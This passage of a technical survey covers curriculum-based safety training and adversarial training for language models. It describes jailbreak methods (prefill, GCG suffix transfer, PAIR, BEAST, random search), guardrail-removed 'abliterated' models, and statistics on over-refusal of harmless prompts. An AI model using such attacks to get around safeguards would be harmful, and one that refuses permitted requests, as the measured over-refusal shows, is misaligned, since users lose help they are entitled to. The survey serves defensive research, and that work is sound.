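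The method then splits the sorted list into three equal buckets and trains the model on the easiest bucket for five epochs, then on the middle one and then on the hardest. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference. In the example above, replacing the reference would reset the bracket to zero and the gradient weight to 0.5, so even a pair the model had already learned would push it further.

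These staged updates come from Curri-DPO, a method that Pattnaik and colleagues developed in 2024 to make models more helpful. Curri-DPO shuffles the pairs inside each bucket. Kumar, Smith and Yadav's method, Staged-Competence, orders them there too, using a rule that Platanios and colleagues introduced for machine translation in 2019. Each pair has a rank d within its bucket, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. At step t of the T steps in a stage, training draws only on pairs whose rank is at most

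$$c(t)=\sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T}+c_0^2}$$

With c₀ = 0.01, the study's setting, the pool holds 1% of the bucket at the start of the stage, 50% after a quarter of the steps, and 87% after three quarters. Raising c₀ to 0.1 would barely change this, as the pool would hold 51% after a quarter of the steps. New pairs enter more and more slowly, which gives the model time to learn each group before harder ones arrive.

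The rule also changes how often the model sees each pair. If every batch is a uniform draw from the open pool, a pair's chance of selection at any step is 1/c times its chance under ordinary shuffling. With c₀ close to zero, t/T equals c², so adding up these chances from the moment the pair enters gives

$$\int_d^1\frac{1}{c}\,2c\,dc=2(1-d)$$

The easiest pair in a bucket therefore appears about ten times in five epochs, twice as often as under ordinary shuffling. The median pair appears five times, and the hardest almost never. So the growing pool both orders pairs from easy to hard and gives easy pairs more weight.

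### What each part of the method adds

The training pairs came from two public datasets whose labels did not reliably show whether an answer was safe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred answer is only the safer of two, and it was unsafe in 82% of pairs. In HH-RLHF, annotators often rejected an answer for being unhelpful, and 87% of the rejected answers were safe. Kumar, Smith and Yadav kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs.

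The experiments used Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi-1.5 9B, each trained with three random seeds. All three were "abliterated" versions, with their built-in safety guardrails removed, and gave harmful answers to 73% to 94% of the harmful requests in the test sets. The comparison includes methods that use only some parts of Staged-Competence. The table averages the results over the three models. "Harmful responses" refers to responses to plain harmful requests from three benchmarks. A prefill attack supplies the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer and lets the model continue.

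| Method | Order of the pairs | Reference updates | Harmful responses, % | Prefill success, % | GCG success, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | Random | No | 23.5 | 45.3 | 23.9 |
| Sequential | Fixed, easy to hard | No | 19.3 | 40.8 | 18.9 |
| Curri-DPO | Three buckets, shuffled inside | Yes | 19.1 | 34.9 | 19.4 |
| Sqrt-Competence | One growing pool | No | 13.9 | 33.2 | 14.6 |
| Staged-Competence | A growing pool in each of three buckets | Yes | 9.9 | 22.6 | 8.8 |

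The sequential run comes closest to a test of order alone, because it uses every pair equally often and never updates the reference. It lowered the rate of harmful responses by about 4 points. The growing pool lowered it by almost 10 points without any reference updates, but it also uses easy pairs more often, so the extra gain may come from this reweighting. The ranking also depends on the model. On Llama, the fixed order gave fewer harmful responses than the growing pool (16.5% versus 18.3%), while on Qwen it gave far more (34.5% versus 18.8%).

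The experiments don't include a hard-to-easy run, so the benefit of the sequential run could come from grouping pairs of similar difficulty rather than from starting with the easy ones. They also don't include a run that updates the reference model between randomly chosen buckets, which matters because each update lets the model move further from where it began. By the end of training, the log-probability gap between safe and harmful answers was about 2.5 times as large with Staged-Competence as with standard DPO. Part of that difference would probably appear with the pairs in any order.

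The larger shift seems to help against prefill attacks. Earlier work found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which a prefill attack skips. Kumar, Smith and Yadav measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in harmful answers. Between the 20th and the 100th token, the average reduction was 3.3 with standard DPO and 9.0 with Staged-Competence, so the model can still stop a harmful answer after the attacker has started it.

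The method also generalised to kinds of harm that were rare in training. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts, and the rate of harmful responses to these prompts fell from 29.7% to 7.5%. In the common categories, it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. Both rates fell by about three quarters, although Kumar, Smith and Yadav stress that the drop in percentage points is larger in the rare categories.

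Running three seeds was important. In a single run with a somewhat larger training set, Qwen trained with Staged-Competence gave harmful responses to 4.0% of requests, but the three-seed average was 13.3%. The abstract in the ICML 2026 listing of *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* still gives older, larger reductions of 16% for harmful responses and 20% for attacks, compared with 13.6 and 16.5 percentage points across three seeds.

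The claims about data efficiency and model size still depend on single runs. Staged-Competence trained on 75% of the pairs did better than standard DPO trained on all of them, for both Llama and Qwen. With half the pairs, it still did better on Llama but did worse on Qwen, where harmful responses rose to 46.0%, compared with 32.9% for standard DPO on the full data. Across three sizes of Qwen3, its advantage grew from 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 29 points at 8 billion.

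A repeat on a larger and noisier dataset gave uneven gains. Staged-Competence reduced harmful responses from 58.5% to 23.2% on Qwen but only from 72.2% to 65.6% on Llama. Standard DPO on the smaller, cleaned dataset had already reduced Llama's rate to 22.2%. For Llama, the choice of dataset mattered more than the order of the examples, though the two datasets differ in more than label quality.

Developers normally start from models that already have guardrails, and the method had little room to improve those. On the original versions of the three models, fewer than 1% of responses were harmful after standard DPO on two of the three benchmarks. On the third, SorryBench, Staged-Competence lowered the rate from 6.7% to 3.8% for Llama, 5.3% to 4.9% for Qwen and 5.1% to 3.3% for Yi, each in a single run. These tests used plain requests, so they don't show whether the method makes a model that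 already has safety training harder to jailbreak.

### Transferred and re-optimised attacks

Averaged over five attacks and three models, the attack success rate fell from 37.4% with standard DPO to 20.9% with Staged-Competence. The attacks differ in how much they were able to use the trained model:

- GCG optimised a 20-token suffix against the original model with its guardrails, for each of 398 harmful requests. Kumar, Smith and Yadav then reused the suffixes, unchanged, on every trained version.
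- The prefill attack used the same 400 prompts and answer openings for every model.
- BEAST, PAIR and a random search over suffixes optimised their prompts against each trained model separately, on 40 harmful requests.

Reusing GCG suffixes fitted to the original model favours any method that changes the model a lot, because the old suffixes may stop working even if equally good ones exist for the new weights. Staged-Competence shifts the model's probabilities further than standard DPO, so part of its advantage under GCG could come from this effect.

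The published averages imply that the mean success rate of the three re-optimised attacks fell from about 39% to 24%, while the mean for the two fixed attacks, GCG and prefill, fell from about 35% to 16%. The benefit therefore remains but is proportionally smaller when the attack can adapt to the trained model. The difference is largest on Qwen, where the success rate fell from 46% to 18% under the fixed attacks but only from 49% to 40% under the re-optimised ones. On Yi, by contrast, the re-optimised attacks' success rate fell from 34% to 9%.

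These searches were also fairly small. The random search tried 16 replacements in each of 80 rounds, or 1,280 candidates per request, and never restarted. PAIR rewrote each request at most ten times. Kumar, Smith and Yadav call the random-search results a lower bound on what a larger budget would achieve. All three attacks search against the defended model, but none exploits knowledge of how Staged-Competence works, so they are not fully adaptive.

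GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, cleaned the training data and judged all the answers. In a check of 200 answers, it agreed with human annotators on 93%, and in 13 of the 14 disagreements it had rated a harmful answer as safe. Kumar, Smith and Yadav infer that the true gap between the methods is, if anything, larger than reported. That follows only if the judge misses a similar share of harmful answers from each model.

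### Hardest prompts first

Gupta and colleagues began with 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks that wrap harmful requests in role-play, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings. They targeted Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, both with their normal safety training. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the target model, ran three safety classifiers on every response, and defined a prompt's difficulty as the share of responses that at least two classifiers labeled harmful.

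A prompt enters the eligible pool only if some, but not all, of the model's 64 responses to it are harmful. If none are harmful, there is no failure to correct, and if all are, there is no safe answer to learn from. The 8B model never failed on 2,607 of the 5,000 prompts and always failed on 5, which left 2,388 in the pool.

For each eligible prompt, Gupta and colleagues randomly picked one of the model's own safe responses as the training target. They then trained the model with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of the target response and, unlike DPO, uses no rejected response. Each prompt kept the same target in every run, so differences between runs can't come from better or worse targets.

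The hard run works through the pool from the highest failure rate to the lowest, and the random run takes the same pool in random order. Gupta and colleagues compare the two runs after each has gone through half the pool. On the 8B model, the hardest half contains prompts that fail at least about 9% of the time (6 of 64 attempts). Most of the other half are close to solved, and 39% of them failed just once. A single failure is a poor measure of a prompt's exact difficulty, because a prompt with a true failure rate of 1% has a 47% chance of failing at least once in 64 attempts.

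Two of the runs add harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, such as an elaborate role-play that ends with an innocent request, and alternate them one for one with the harmful prompts. A control run trains only on ordinary harmless prompts. The table shows how often attacks succeed and how often the model refuses harmless jailbreak-like prompts, both on held-out WildJailbreak data.

| Training data | 8B: attack success, % | 8B: harmless refused, % | 3B: attack success, % | 3B: harmless refused, % |
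|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.5 | 22.4 | 20.1 | 14.3 |
| Ordinary harmless prompts (control) | 12.8 | 32.4 | 11.8 | 17.6 |
| Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 1.1 | 90.0 |
| Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 0.9 | 91.4 |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1 | 49.0 | 3.4 | 66.2 |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 52.4 |

Without the harmless prompts, selection hardly mattered. Training on the hardest half made the 8B model one point safer than training on the random half, and made the 3B model slightly less safe. With either half, the models learned to refuse almost anything that looked like a jailbreak, so better selection had few successful attacks left to prevent.

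With the harmless prompts mixed in, training on the hardest half cut the remaining attack success by about three points on each model, but it also made the models refuse more harmless jailbreak-like prompts, by 19 points on the 8B model and 14 on the 3B model. The 8B model showed the same pattern on another test set, WildGuardMix, where training on the hardest half instead of the random half lowered attack success from 4.4% to 2.9% but raised refusals of harmless jailbreak-like prompts from 39.8% to 51.2%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the easier prompts in the random half teach the model to make finer distinctions.

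It is harder to tell whether hard prompts give a better trade-off or only a more cautious model, because training on a random half with fewer harmless prompts mixed in also makes a model more cautious. On the 8B model, the two random runs had attack success rates of 7.9% with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and 3.1% with no harmless ones. A straight line between them gives a refusal rate of about 58% at an attack success rate of 5.1%. The hardest half reached that attack success rate with 49% refusals, which looks like an advantage. But the true curve between the random runs may bend below the line, and measuring by how much would require runs with other mixing ratios.

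The three-point safety gain also comes from a single seed, and the control runs show that other factors can cause changes larger than that. On the 3B model, training on ordinary harmless prompts lowered attack success from 20.1% to 11.8%, but doubling the number of those prompts raised it to 15.7%, a change of about four points without any harmful prompts. The matching gains on the 8B and 3B models make pure chance less likely, although both models belong to the same family.

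Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference between their runs to which half of the pool each had seen, but the runs also differ in order. The hard run goes from the hardest prompts to the easiest, while the random run is shuffled. The learning rate adds to this difference because it falls along a cosine curve to about half its peak by the reported checkpoint, so the most difficult prompts in the hard run receive the largest updates. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that they chose the halfway point after looking at how difficulty was distributed.

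### Why both results can hold

The biggest difference is in the starting models. Llama 3 8B with its guardrails already resists most jailbreaks, so it has little to learn from a prompt on which it fails once in 64 attempts. An abliterated model complies with most harmful requests, so it needs even the easy pairs to learn to refuse. Under Gupta and colleagues' measure, many requests could have a failure rate near 1 for an abliterated model. Any with a rate of exactly 1 would drop out of the pool, because even their hardest prompts are ones that the model already answers safely some of the time.

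The scores also measure different things. Kumar, Smith and Yadav's margin takes one answer to a plain request and compares its wording with two stored answers. The failure rate measures how often a jailbreak gets a harmful answer. A model may readily refuse a direct request but often comply when the same request is part of a role-play, so that request could be easy by one score and hard by the other.

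The losses may also respond differently to hard examples. Developers doing general preference training often filter out pairs that are too difficult, but *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports that these pairs can still improve a model when a supervised loss on the preferred answer replaces the preference loss. This fits both safety studies, since Kumar, Smith and Yadav postpone hard pairs under DPO and Gupta and colleagues favour hard prompts under supervised fine-tuning. The support is indirect because the 2026 paper estimates difficulty from the ratings in the preference data and doesn't test robustness to attacks.

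The two studies' controls also test different things. Kumar, Smith and Yadav give every method the same set of pairs and change when, and sometimes how often, the model sees them. Gupta and colleagues compare different halves of a pool. A developer could act on both results by selecting the prompts on which a model fails at least 10% of the time and then presenting the easier of these first. Neither study tested that combination.

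Their measures of over-refusal are not comparable either. Staged-Competence left refusals on XSTest at 1.1% or less on all three models. XSTest's harmless prompts are worded like unsafe requests, whereas the large increases in refusals that Gupta and colleagues found came from harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks. The low XSTest rates therefore don't rule out the same problem in Kumar, Smith and Yadav's models. Their method slightly reduced general ability, lowering scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

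Neither method is strictly self-paced. Kumar, Packer and Koller's rule recomputes each example's loss as the model learns, but both safety studies score difficulty only once, with the starting model. After a few hundred updates, the model may never fail on a prompt it used to fail half the time, yet that prompt stays near the top of the list. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) comes closer, with a form of DPO that chooses the next group of training pairs based on the model's current state of learning. It compares this self-paced form with fixed orders and reports gains in general helpfulness on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but it does not study robustness to jailbreaks.

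Both studies also lack an inner maximisation, meaning that they don't search for new attacks as the model trains. Kumar, Smith and Yadav train on plain harmful requests and use attacks only for testing. Gupta and colleagues train on jailbreaks selected because they make the target model fail, but the collection stays fixed while the model changes. Both sets of results therefore bear on how to arrange a given set of prompts, not on how to order or weight attacks continually generated against the current model, as in R2D2 or training with a separate attacker model.

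### An experiment to separate order, selection and reweighting

A cleaner experiment would use one model with normal safety training, one pool of jailbreaks, one difficulty score and one loss. It would vary three things independently:

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Selection | Hardest half of the pool, or a random half |
| Order | Easy to hard, hard to easy, or shuffled |
| Weight in the loss | Equal, or in proportion to the failure rate |

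This gives 12 combinations. Every run would have the same number of updates, the same harmless prompts and the same total weight on harmful prompts. The learning rate would have to stay constant, because otherwise the order would again determine the size of each prompt's update.

Three seeds per combination would make 36 runs. If the attack success rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of two points, reliably detecting a difference of 2.8 points takes about eight runs per group. If selection has a similar effect under every order and weighting, the comparison between the hardest half and the random half can pool 18 runs per group. The training would take little compute, because Gupta and colleagues' mixed runs on the 8B model reached the reported checkpoint after about 240 updates of ten prompts each.

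For DPO, a further run could test the growing pool directly by shuffling the pairs throughout training but using each one 2(1 − d) times as often as the average. If this run matched Sqrt-Competence, the benefit would come from seeing easy pairs more often, not from their order. Similarly, updating the reference model between three random buckets would measure the effect of the updates.

A self-paced version would also need to recompute the failure rates during training. With 64 responses for each of 2,388 prompts, each round of scoring takes about 153,000 responses. Using eight responses per prompt would cut that to about 19,000, but it would raise the standard error of a measured 10% failure rate from about 4 percentage points to 11, making it much harder to tell moderately hard prompts from easy ones.

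Researchers should also run each combination with several proportions of harmless prompts, to compare attack success at equal refusal rates. They should optimise the attacks against each trained model, because the results on Qwen show that much of an apparent gain can disappear under such attacks.

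## The cost in accuracy and helpfulness

Models trained to resist attacks often handle ordinary inputs worse, and the extra refusals that Gupta and colleagues measured are one example. Image classifiers lose clean accuracy, while chat models mainly refuse more harmless requests. The effect on text classifiers is less predictable, because some kinds of adversarial training improve their clean accuracy.

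### Predictive but fragile features

Tsipras and colleagues gave an influential explanation of this tradeoff in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019), a study of image classifiers. Some features predict the correct label well on average, but an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change. A classifier trained only for accuracy uses these features, while a robust classifier has to ignore them and so loses the information they carry.

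In their data model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has d + 1 features:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

The first feature is reliable. Each of the others is almost pure noise, with a slight lean η towards the correct label.

Suppose p is 0.95, η is 0.03 and there are 10,000 weak features. Their average lies around +0.03 or −0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can shift that average to the wrong side, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The same attacker can't change the sign of x₁. A classifier that uses only x₁ therefore scores 95% with or without the attack, but its clean accuracy is almost five points lower than that of a classifier that uses the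 average.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this trade-off. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most pδ/(1 − p). When p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. More training data wouldn't raise this limit, because it applies even to a classifier built from the exact data distribution.

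Word choice can play the same role in text. TextFooler changed a classifier's label for a film review partly by replacing "contrived" with "engineered". Critics probably use "contrived" more often in bad reviews, so the word is evidence of a negative review, but a classifier that resists the swap has to give that evidence less weight.

The proof assumes that the attacker can reverse the weak features and that the strong feature is sometimes wrong. Real data may not meet both conditions. Yang and colleagues argued in 2020 that the classes in standard image benchmarks are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If so, the accuracy lost on those benchmarks comes from training methods and limited data, and better methods could recover it.

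### TRADES and the weight on robustness

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2019, lets the developer choose the balance between accuracy and robustness. It splits the robust error, the share of inputs that the model gets wrong under attack, into two parts. The natural error is the share the model gets wrong even without an attack. The boundary error is the share it gets right without an attack, but which is close enough to the decision boundary for an attack to succeed. In the example above, the averaging classifier has a natural error of 0.1% and a boundary error of 99.7%, while the classifier that uses only x₁ has a natural error of 5% and a boundary error of zero.

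Training can't minimise the boundary error directly, so TRADES uses a substitute:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\lambda\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct predictions on clean inputs. The second measures how far a perturbation can move the predicted probabilities f, whatever the label, and λ sets the weight of this second term. In the original experiments on CIFAR-10, raising this weight from 1 to 6 increased accuracy under 20 steps of projected gradient descent from 49.1% to 56.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 88.6% to 84.9%.

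Zhu, Liu and colleagues found a much worse trade-off when they applied TRADES to BERT in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 87.2%, while accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 8.1% to 9.5%. On news articles, clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points and accuracy under attack rose by 13.4.

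### Why small perturbations can raise clean accuracy

ALUM's loss has the same structure as TRADES's, yet ALUM improved clean accuracy on most tasks. Liu and colleagues took BERT models that had received ordinary pretraining, longer ordinary pretraining or ALUM pretraining, and fine-tuned them all in the same ordinary way on several tasks.

| Task | Ordinary | Ordinary, longer | ALUM |
|---|---|---|---|
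| Question answering (SQuAD 1.1, F1) | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| Question answering with unanswerable questions (SQuAD 2.0, F1) | 76.5 | 77.8 | 80.2 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI, accuracy) | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| The same, on unfamiliar kinds of text | 84.4 | 84.8 | 86.1 |
| Commonsense reasoning (HellaSWAG, accuracy) | 39.5 | 40.3 | 44.0 |

ALUM also raised scores on three biomedical tasks by 0.8 to 2.3 points, although BERT's pretraining data came only from Wikipedia. The HellaSWAG result contrasts with that of Wu and colleagues, whose model's score on the same task fell by 3.4 points when they applied embedding perturbations during fine-tuning. The stage of training at which a perturbation is applied may therefore matter as much as the perturbation itself.

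The gains were smaller for RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was trained on over ten times as much text. Another 100,000 steps of ordinary pretraining raised the larger version's MNLI accuracy from 90.2% to only 90.3%, whereas ALUM raised it to 90.9%. Across eight tasks, ALUM improved six scores by less than a point each, left one unchanged and lowered the sentence-similarity score from 92.4 to 92.1. Liu and colleagues took the baseline scores from an earlier paper, so differences in fine-tuning may account for some of these small changes.

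A one-dimensional model in Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, helps to explain how a perturbation can improve accuracy. The model predicts y as θx. Adding a penalty for the change in prediction under a fixed perturbation δ gives

$$(\theta x-y)^2+\big(\theta(x+\delta)-\theta x\big)^2=(\theta x-y)^2+\delta^2\theta^2$$

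The perturbation acts as a penalty on large values of θ, as in ridge regression. The best slope is the average of xy divided by the sum of δ² and the average of x². If the average of xy is 0.5 and the average of x² is 1, the slope is 0.5 without a perturbation, 0.495 with δ = 0.1 and 0.25 with δ = 1. A slight reduction in the slope can keep a model from fitting noise in its training data, but a large one makes the model respond too weakly to real differences between inputs.

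ALUM can change each number in an embedding by at most 0.00001, far too little to turn one word into another. It therefore doesn't force the model to ignore predictive words, as robustness to synonym swaps can. Liu and colleagues offer two further, untested explanations. Unlabelled text may help reconcile accuracy with robustness, and perturbed embeddings may stay closer to realistic inputs than perturbed pixels do.

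Zhu, Liu and colleagues reach a similar view of perturbation size from a first-order approximation. If an attack takes k gradient steps δ₁ to δₖ with step size α, then

$$L(x+\delta_1+\dots+\delta_k)\;\approx\;L(x)+\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2$$

The adversarial loss already contains the clean loss, and larger attack steps give more weight to the rest of the adversarial loss. In an experiment that trained BERT on SST-2 with projected gradient descent, increasing the step size raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. With the largest steps, training didn't converge.

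### The 2022 comparison on film reviews

Altinisik and colleagues compared three approaches to training BERT for sentiment analysis. The first is data augmentation, which adds reworded reviews before training without trying to fool the model. For example, back-translation translates a review into another language and back, while SSMBA masks some words and fills them in with a language model. The second approach trains on word-level attacks such as A2T. The third perturbs embeddings, either with projected gradient descent on the usual loss or with a smoothness penalty like ALUM's.

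The table gives results for models trained on long film reviews from IMDB. Attack success is the average over four word-substitution attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy, IMDB | Clean accuracy, Yelp | Attack success | Training time, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49% | 91.24% | 63.8% | 79 |
| SSMBA | 93.49% | 91.17% | 61.0% | 113 |
| Back-translation | 93.44% | 91.50% | 41.6% | 211 |
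| A2T | 92.59% | 89.97% | 59.5% | 1,601 |
| A2T with BERT's replacements | 92.70% | 89.15% | 49.2% | 1,494 |
| Embeddings, usual loss | 93.80% | 92.11% | 66.2% | 158 |
| Embeddings, smoothness penalty | 93.24% | 92.09% | 71.4% | 163 |

Training on word-level attacks improved robustness but lowered accuracy by about one point on IMDB and one to two points on Yelp, whose reviews the models had not trained on. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that some word replacements changed a review's meaning, so the model learned from wrong labels. Training on embedding perturbations with the usual loss gave the best clean accuracy, but attacks succeeded more often on average than against ordinary BERT. The accuracy gain on IMDB was only 0.31 points, and with 25,000 test reviews, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.16 points.

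The effect varied widely by attack, which the average doesn't show. Training with embedding perturbations and the usual loss lowered A2T's success rate from 59.5% to 43.0% but raised TextFooler's from 80.6% to 94.7%. A2T relies on gradients and TextFooler doesn't, so the training may have caused a form of gradient masking, in which the gradients become less informative but the model doesn't become more robust.

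Back-translation offered the best trade-off, since it cut attack success by 22 points with almost no loss of accuracy. It helped less on a second dataset, made up of short reviews, where it lowered attack success by only 5.5 points, about as much as A2T did. Altinisik and colleagues think the translator can produce more varied rewordings of longer texts.

A test on a larger model also found higher clean accuracy but lower robustness. Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, trained Llama 3 8B with FreeLB on commonsense questions. The trained model answered 74.1% of clean questions correctly, compared with 68.1% for the base model, but its accuracy under attack was 22.1%, compared with 48.0%. The gain in clean accuracy may come from fine-tuning on the task rather than from the perturbations. FreeLB also had higher clean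 accuracy than the base model on the other three tasks, and it was more robust on two of them.

### Learned weights on the steps of an attack

Zhu, Liu and colleagues tried to improve the exchange by learning how much each step of the attack should count. Their method trains on the input

$$x+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\delta_i,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1,\quad w_i\ge 0$$

With β = k and equal weights, this is ordinary projected gradient descent. The method instead adjusts the weights w during training to find the combination of steps that raises the loss most over the whole dataset. The table shows results on SST-2 without and then with learned weights. TA-VAT, a method related to FreeLB, adapts the perturbation to each token.

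| Base method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 89.11% → 88.99% | 12.96% → 16.06% |
| FreeLB | 92.20% → 91.63% | 9.98% → 15.69% |
| TA-VAT | 91.40% → 91.51% | 11.93% → 18.46% |

The changes in clean accuracy are smaller than the sampling error on 872 test sentences, while the gains in robustness exceed it. Accuracy under attack is still below 20%, and the gains disappeared on the longer texts of IMDB, where learned weights changed accuracy under TextFooler by +0.8, −0.7 and −1.7 points for the same three base methods.

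The method from Zhu, Liu and colleagues learns only how to divide the adversarial part of the loss among the steps, although they describe it as putting learnable weights on both the clean and adversarial losses. The balance between the two losses depends on β, which they set by hand and didn't vary, so a developer still has to choose how much accuracy to give up.

### Over-refusal and lost ability in chat models

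For chat models, the measured loss of helpfulness depends heavily on which harmless prompts the evaluator uses. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train one model to rewrite harmful requests so that Llama 3.1 8B would answer them, then trained Llama to refuse the rewritten requests. On five kinds of attack not used in training, the average harmfulness score fell from 0.479 to 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1.

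The trained model refused none of 100 ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, but complied with only 44.4% of the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. Alpaca was an easy test because the harmless examples in the training data came from the same collection. The model may have already refused some XSTest prompts before adversarial training, since Hu and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, complied with only 66.0% of them before such training.

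Compliance varied widely by type of prompt. The model answered 96% of questions about public figures' privacy, but only 24% of prompts with figurative language and 8% of prompts set in a harmless context such as a game or a story. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this pattern by arguing that most jailbreaks use fiction or role-play, so refusing such prompts blocks a common kind of attack. Their argument may justify some refusals of fictional requests, but it doesn't justify refusing figures of speech, or refusing 56% of prompts that use a word with a second, violent meaning.

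The model also lost general ability. Its score on MT-Bench, in which a judging model rates answers out of 10, fell from 7.42 to 5.50, with the largest losses in categories that need reasoning. Over-refusal alone probably doesn't explain a loss concentrated in those categories. Other methods do less damage. For example, Kumar, Smith and Yadav saw only small drops on MMLU with Staged-Competence.

### Remedies for over-refusal

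Over-refusal can arise from a shortcut. If every role-play prompt in the training data is harmful, a model can lower its loss by refusing all role-play, regardless of what the user wants. Ordinary harmless requests do little to correct this, because they contain no role-play.

Adding harmless data that resembles attacks removes the shortcut. In Gupta and colleagues' runs, mixing in harmless jailbreak-like prompts sharply reduced refusals of such prompts and also reduced refusals of plain harmless prompts, although a few more attacks succeeded. Llama 3 8B refused 4.5% of plain harmless prompts before training, 32.0% after training on only the hardest half of the jailbreaks, and 14.3% after the mixed training. In the smaller 3B model, the added data reduced these refusals from 55.1% to 19.0%. Of the three remedies, this one has the clearest evidence for chat models, because both runs used the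 same harmful prompts in the same order.

A second remedy penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour on harmless prompts. A common form adds

$$\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

to the loss, where p_ref is the original model, p_θ is the model in training and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To simplify, suppose each answer is either a refusal or a helpful reply, and the original model refuses a certain kind of harmless request 5% of the time. If training raises this to 6%, the divergence is 0.001. If training raises it to 32%, the divergence is 0.22, so the penalty tolerates small changes but strongly resists large ones.

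The penalty protects behaviour only on prompts like those it covers, so applying it to ordinary conversations can leave the role-play shortcut in place. The penalty also preserves the original model's mistakes, including any needless refusals. Xhonneux and colleagues used such a penalty in the variant that blocked every attack on Phi-3. That variant also changed the training loss and dropped the utility data, so the penalty's effect on refusals is unclear.

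Freezing the original weights is another, less direct way to limit drift. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and expected the frozen ones to preserve helpfulness. The model still lost almost two points on MT-Bench, so even a small number of new weights can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

The third remedy, a calibration step, acts after training. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2026) first compare harmful and harmless requests to find the internal dimensions that matter most for safety. Their version of latent adversarial training attacks the model by masking the features behind refusals, so that it learns to refuse without relying on them. When the model is in use, the calibration step shifts the embeddings of harmless prompts that look harmful towards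 those of clearly harmless ones.

Yi and colleagues report an over-refusal rate of 26.2%, about a tenth lower than the 29.2% for the best earlier adversarial training method. This compares two complete methods, so the calibration may account for only part of the reduction. The calibration also carries a risk, because a harmful prompt that resembles a harmless one might receive the same shift.

### Refusals per harmful answer prevented

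Percentages can make over-refusal look smaller than it is, because most requests to a chat model are probably harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that a model receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are adversarial and harmful and 9,900 are plain and harmless. The table uses the rates that Gupta and colleagues measured on Llama 3 8B.

| | Before training | Hardest half | Hardest half, mixed with harmless jailbreak-like prompts |
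|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 11.5% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| Plain harmless requests refused | 4.5% | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Harmful answers given | 11.5 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| Harmless requests refused | 446 | 3,168 | 1,416 |

Training on the hardest half prevents about 9 harmful answers and causes about 2,700 new refusals of harmless requests, or 290 for each harmful answer prevented. The mixed version prevents about 6 harmful answers and causes about 970 new refusals, or 152 for each harmful answer prevented.

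These ratios depend on the assumed mix. If q is the share of harmful requests, the number of new refusals per harmful answer prevented is

$$\frac{(1-q)\,\Delta r}{q\,\Delta a}$$

where Δr is the rise in refusals and Δa is the fall in attack success. For training on the hardest half, the result is about 2,900 if one request in a thousand is harmful and about 3 if half are. A public chat service and a service under constant attack could therefore reasonably make different choices with the same model.

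The two kinds of error also differ in how much harm they do. Refusing a recipe request wastes a minute of the user's time, while giving detailed help with a weapon could lead to deaths. Other harmful answers only repeat what a search engine would find. Ordinary users and attackers can also try again, so error rates measured on a single attempt overstate the harm of a refusal and understate an attacker's chance of success.

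A developer still has to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer. With the assumed mix, the mixed training is worthwhile if that number is above 152. Leaving out the harmless jailbreak-like prompts would prevent three more harmful answers but cause about 1,750 more needless refusals, so it is worthwhile only if the number is above about 580.

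## Why robustness to one attack often fails against another

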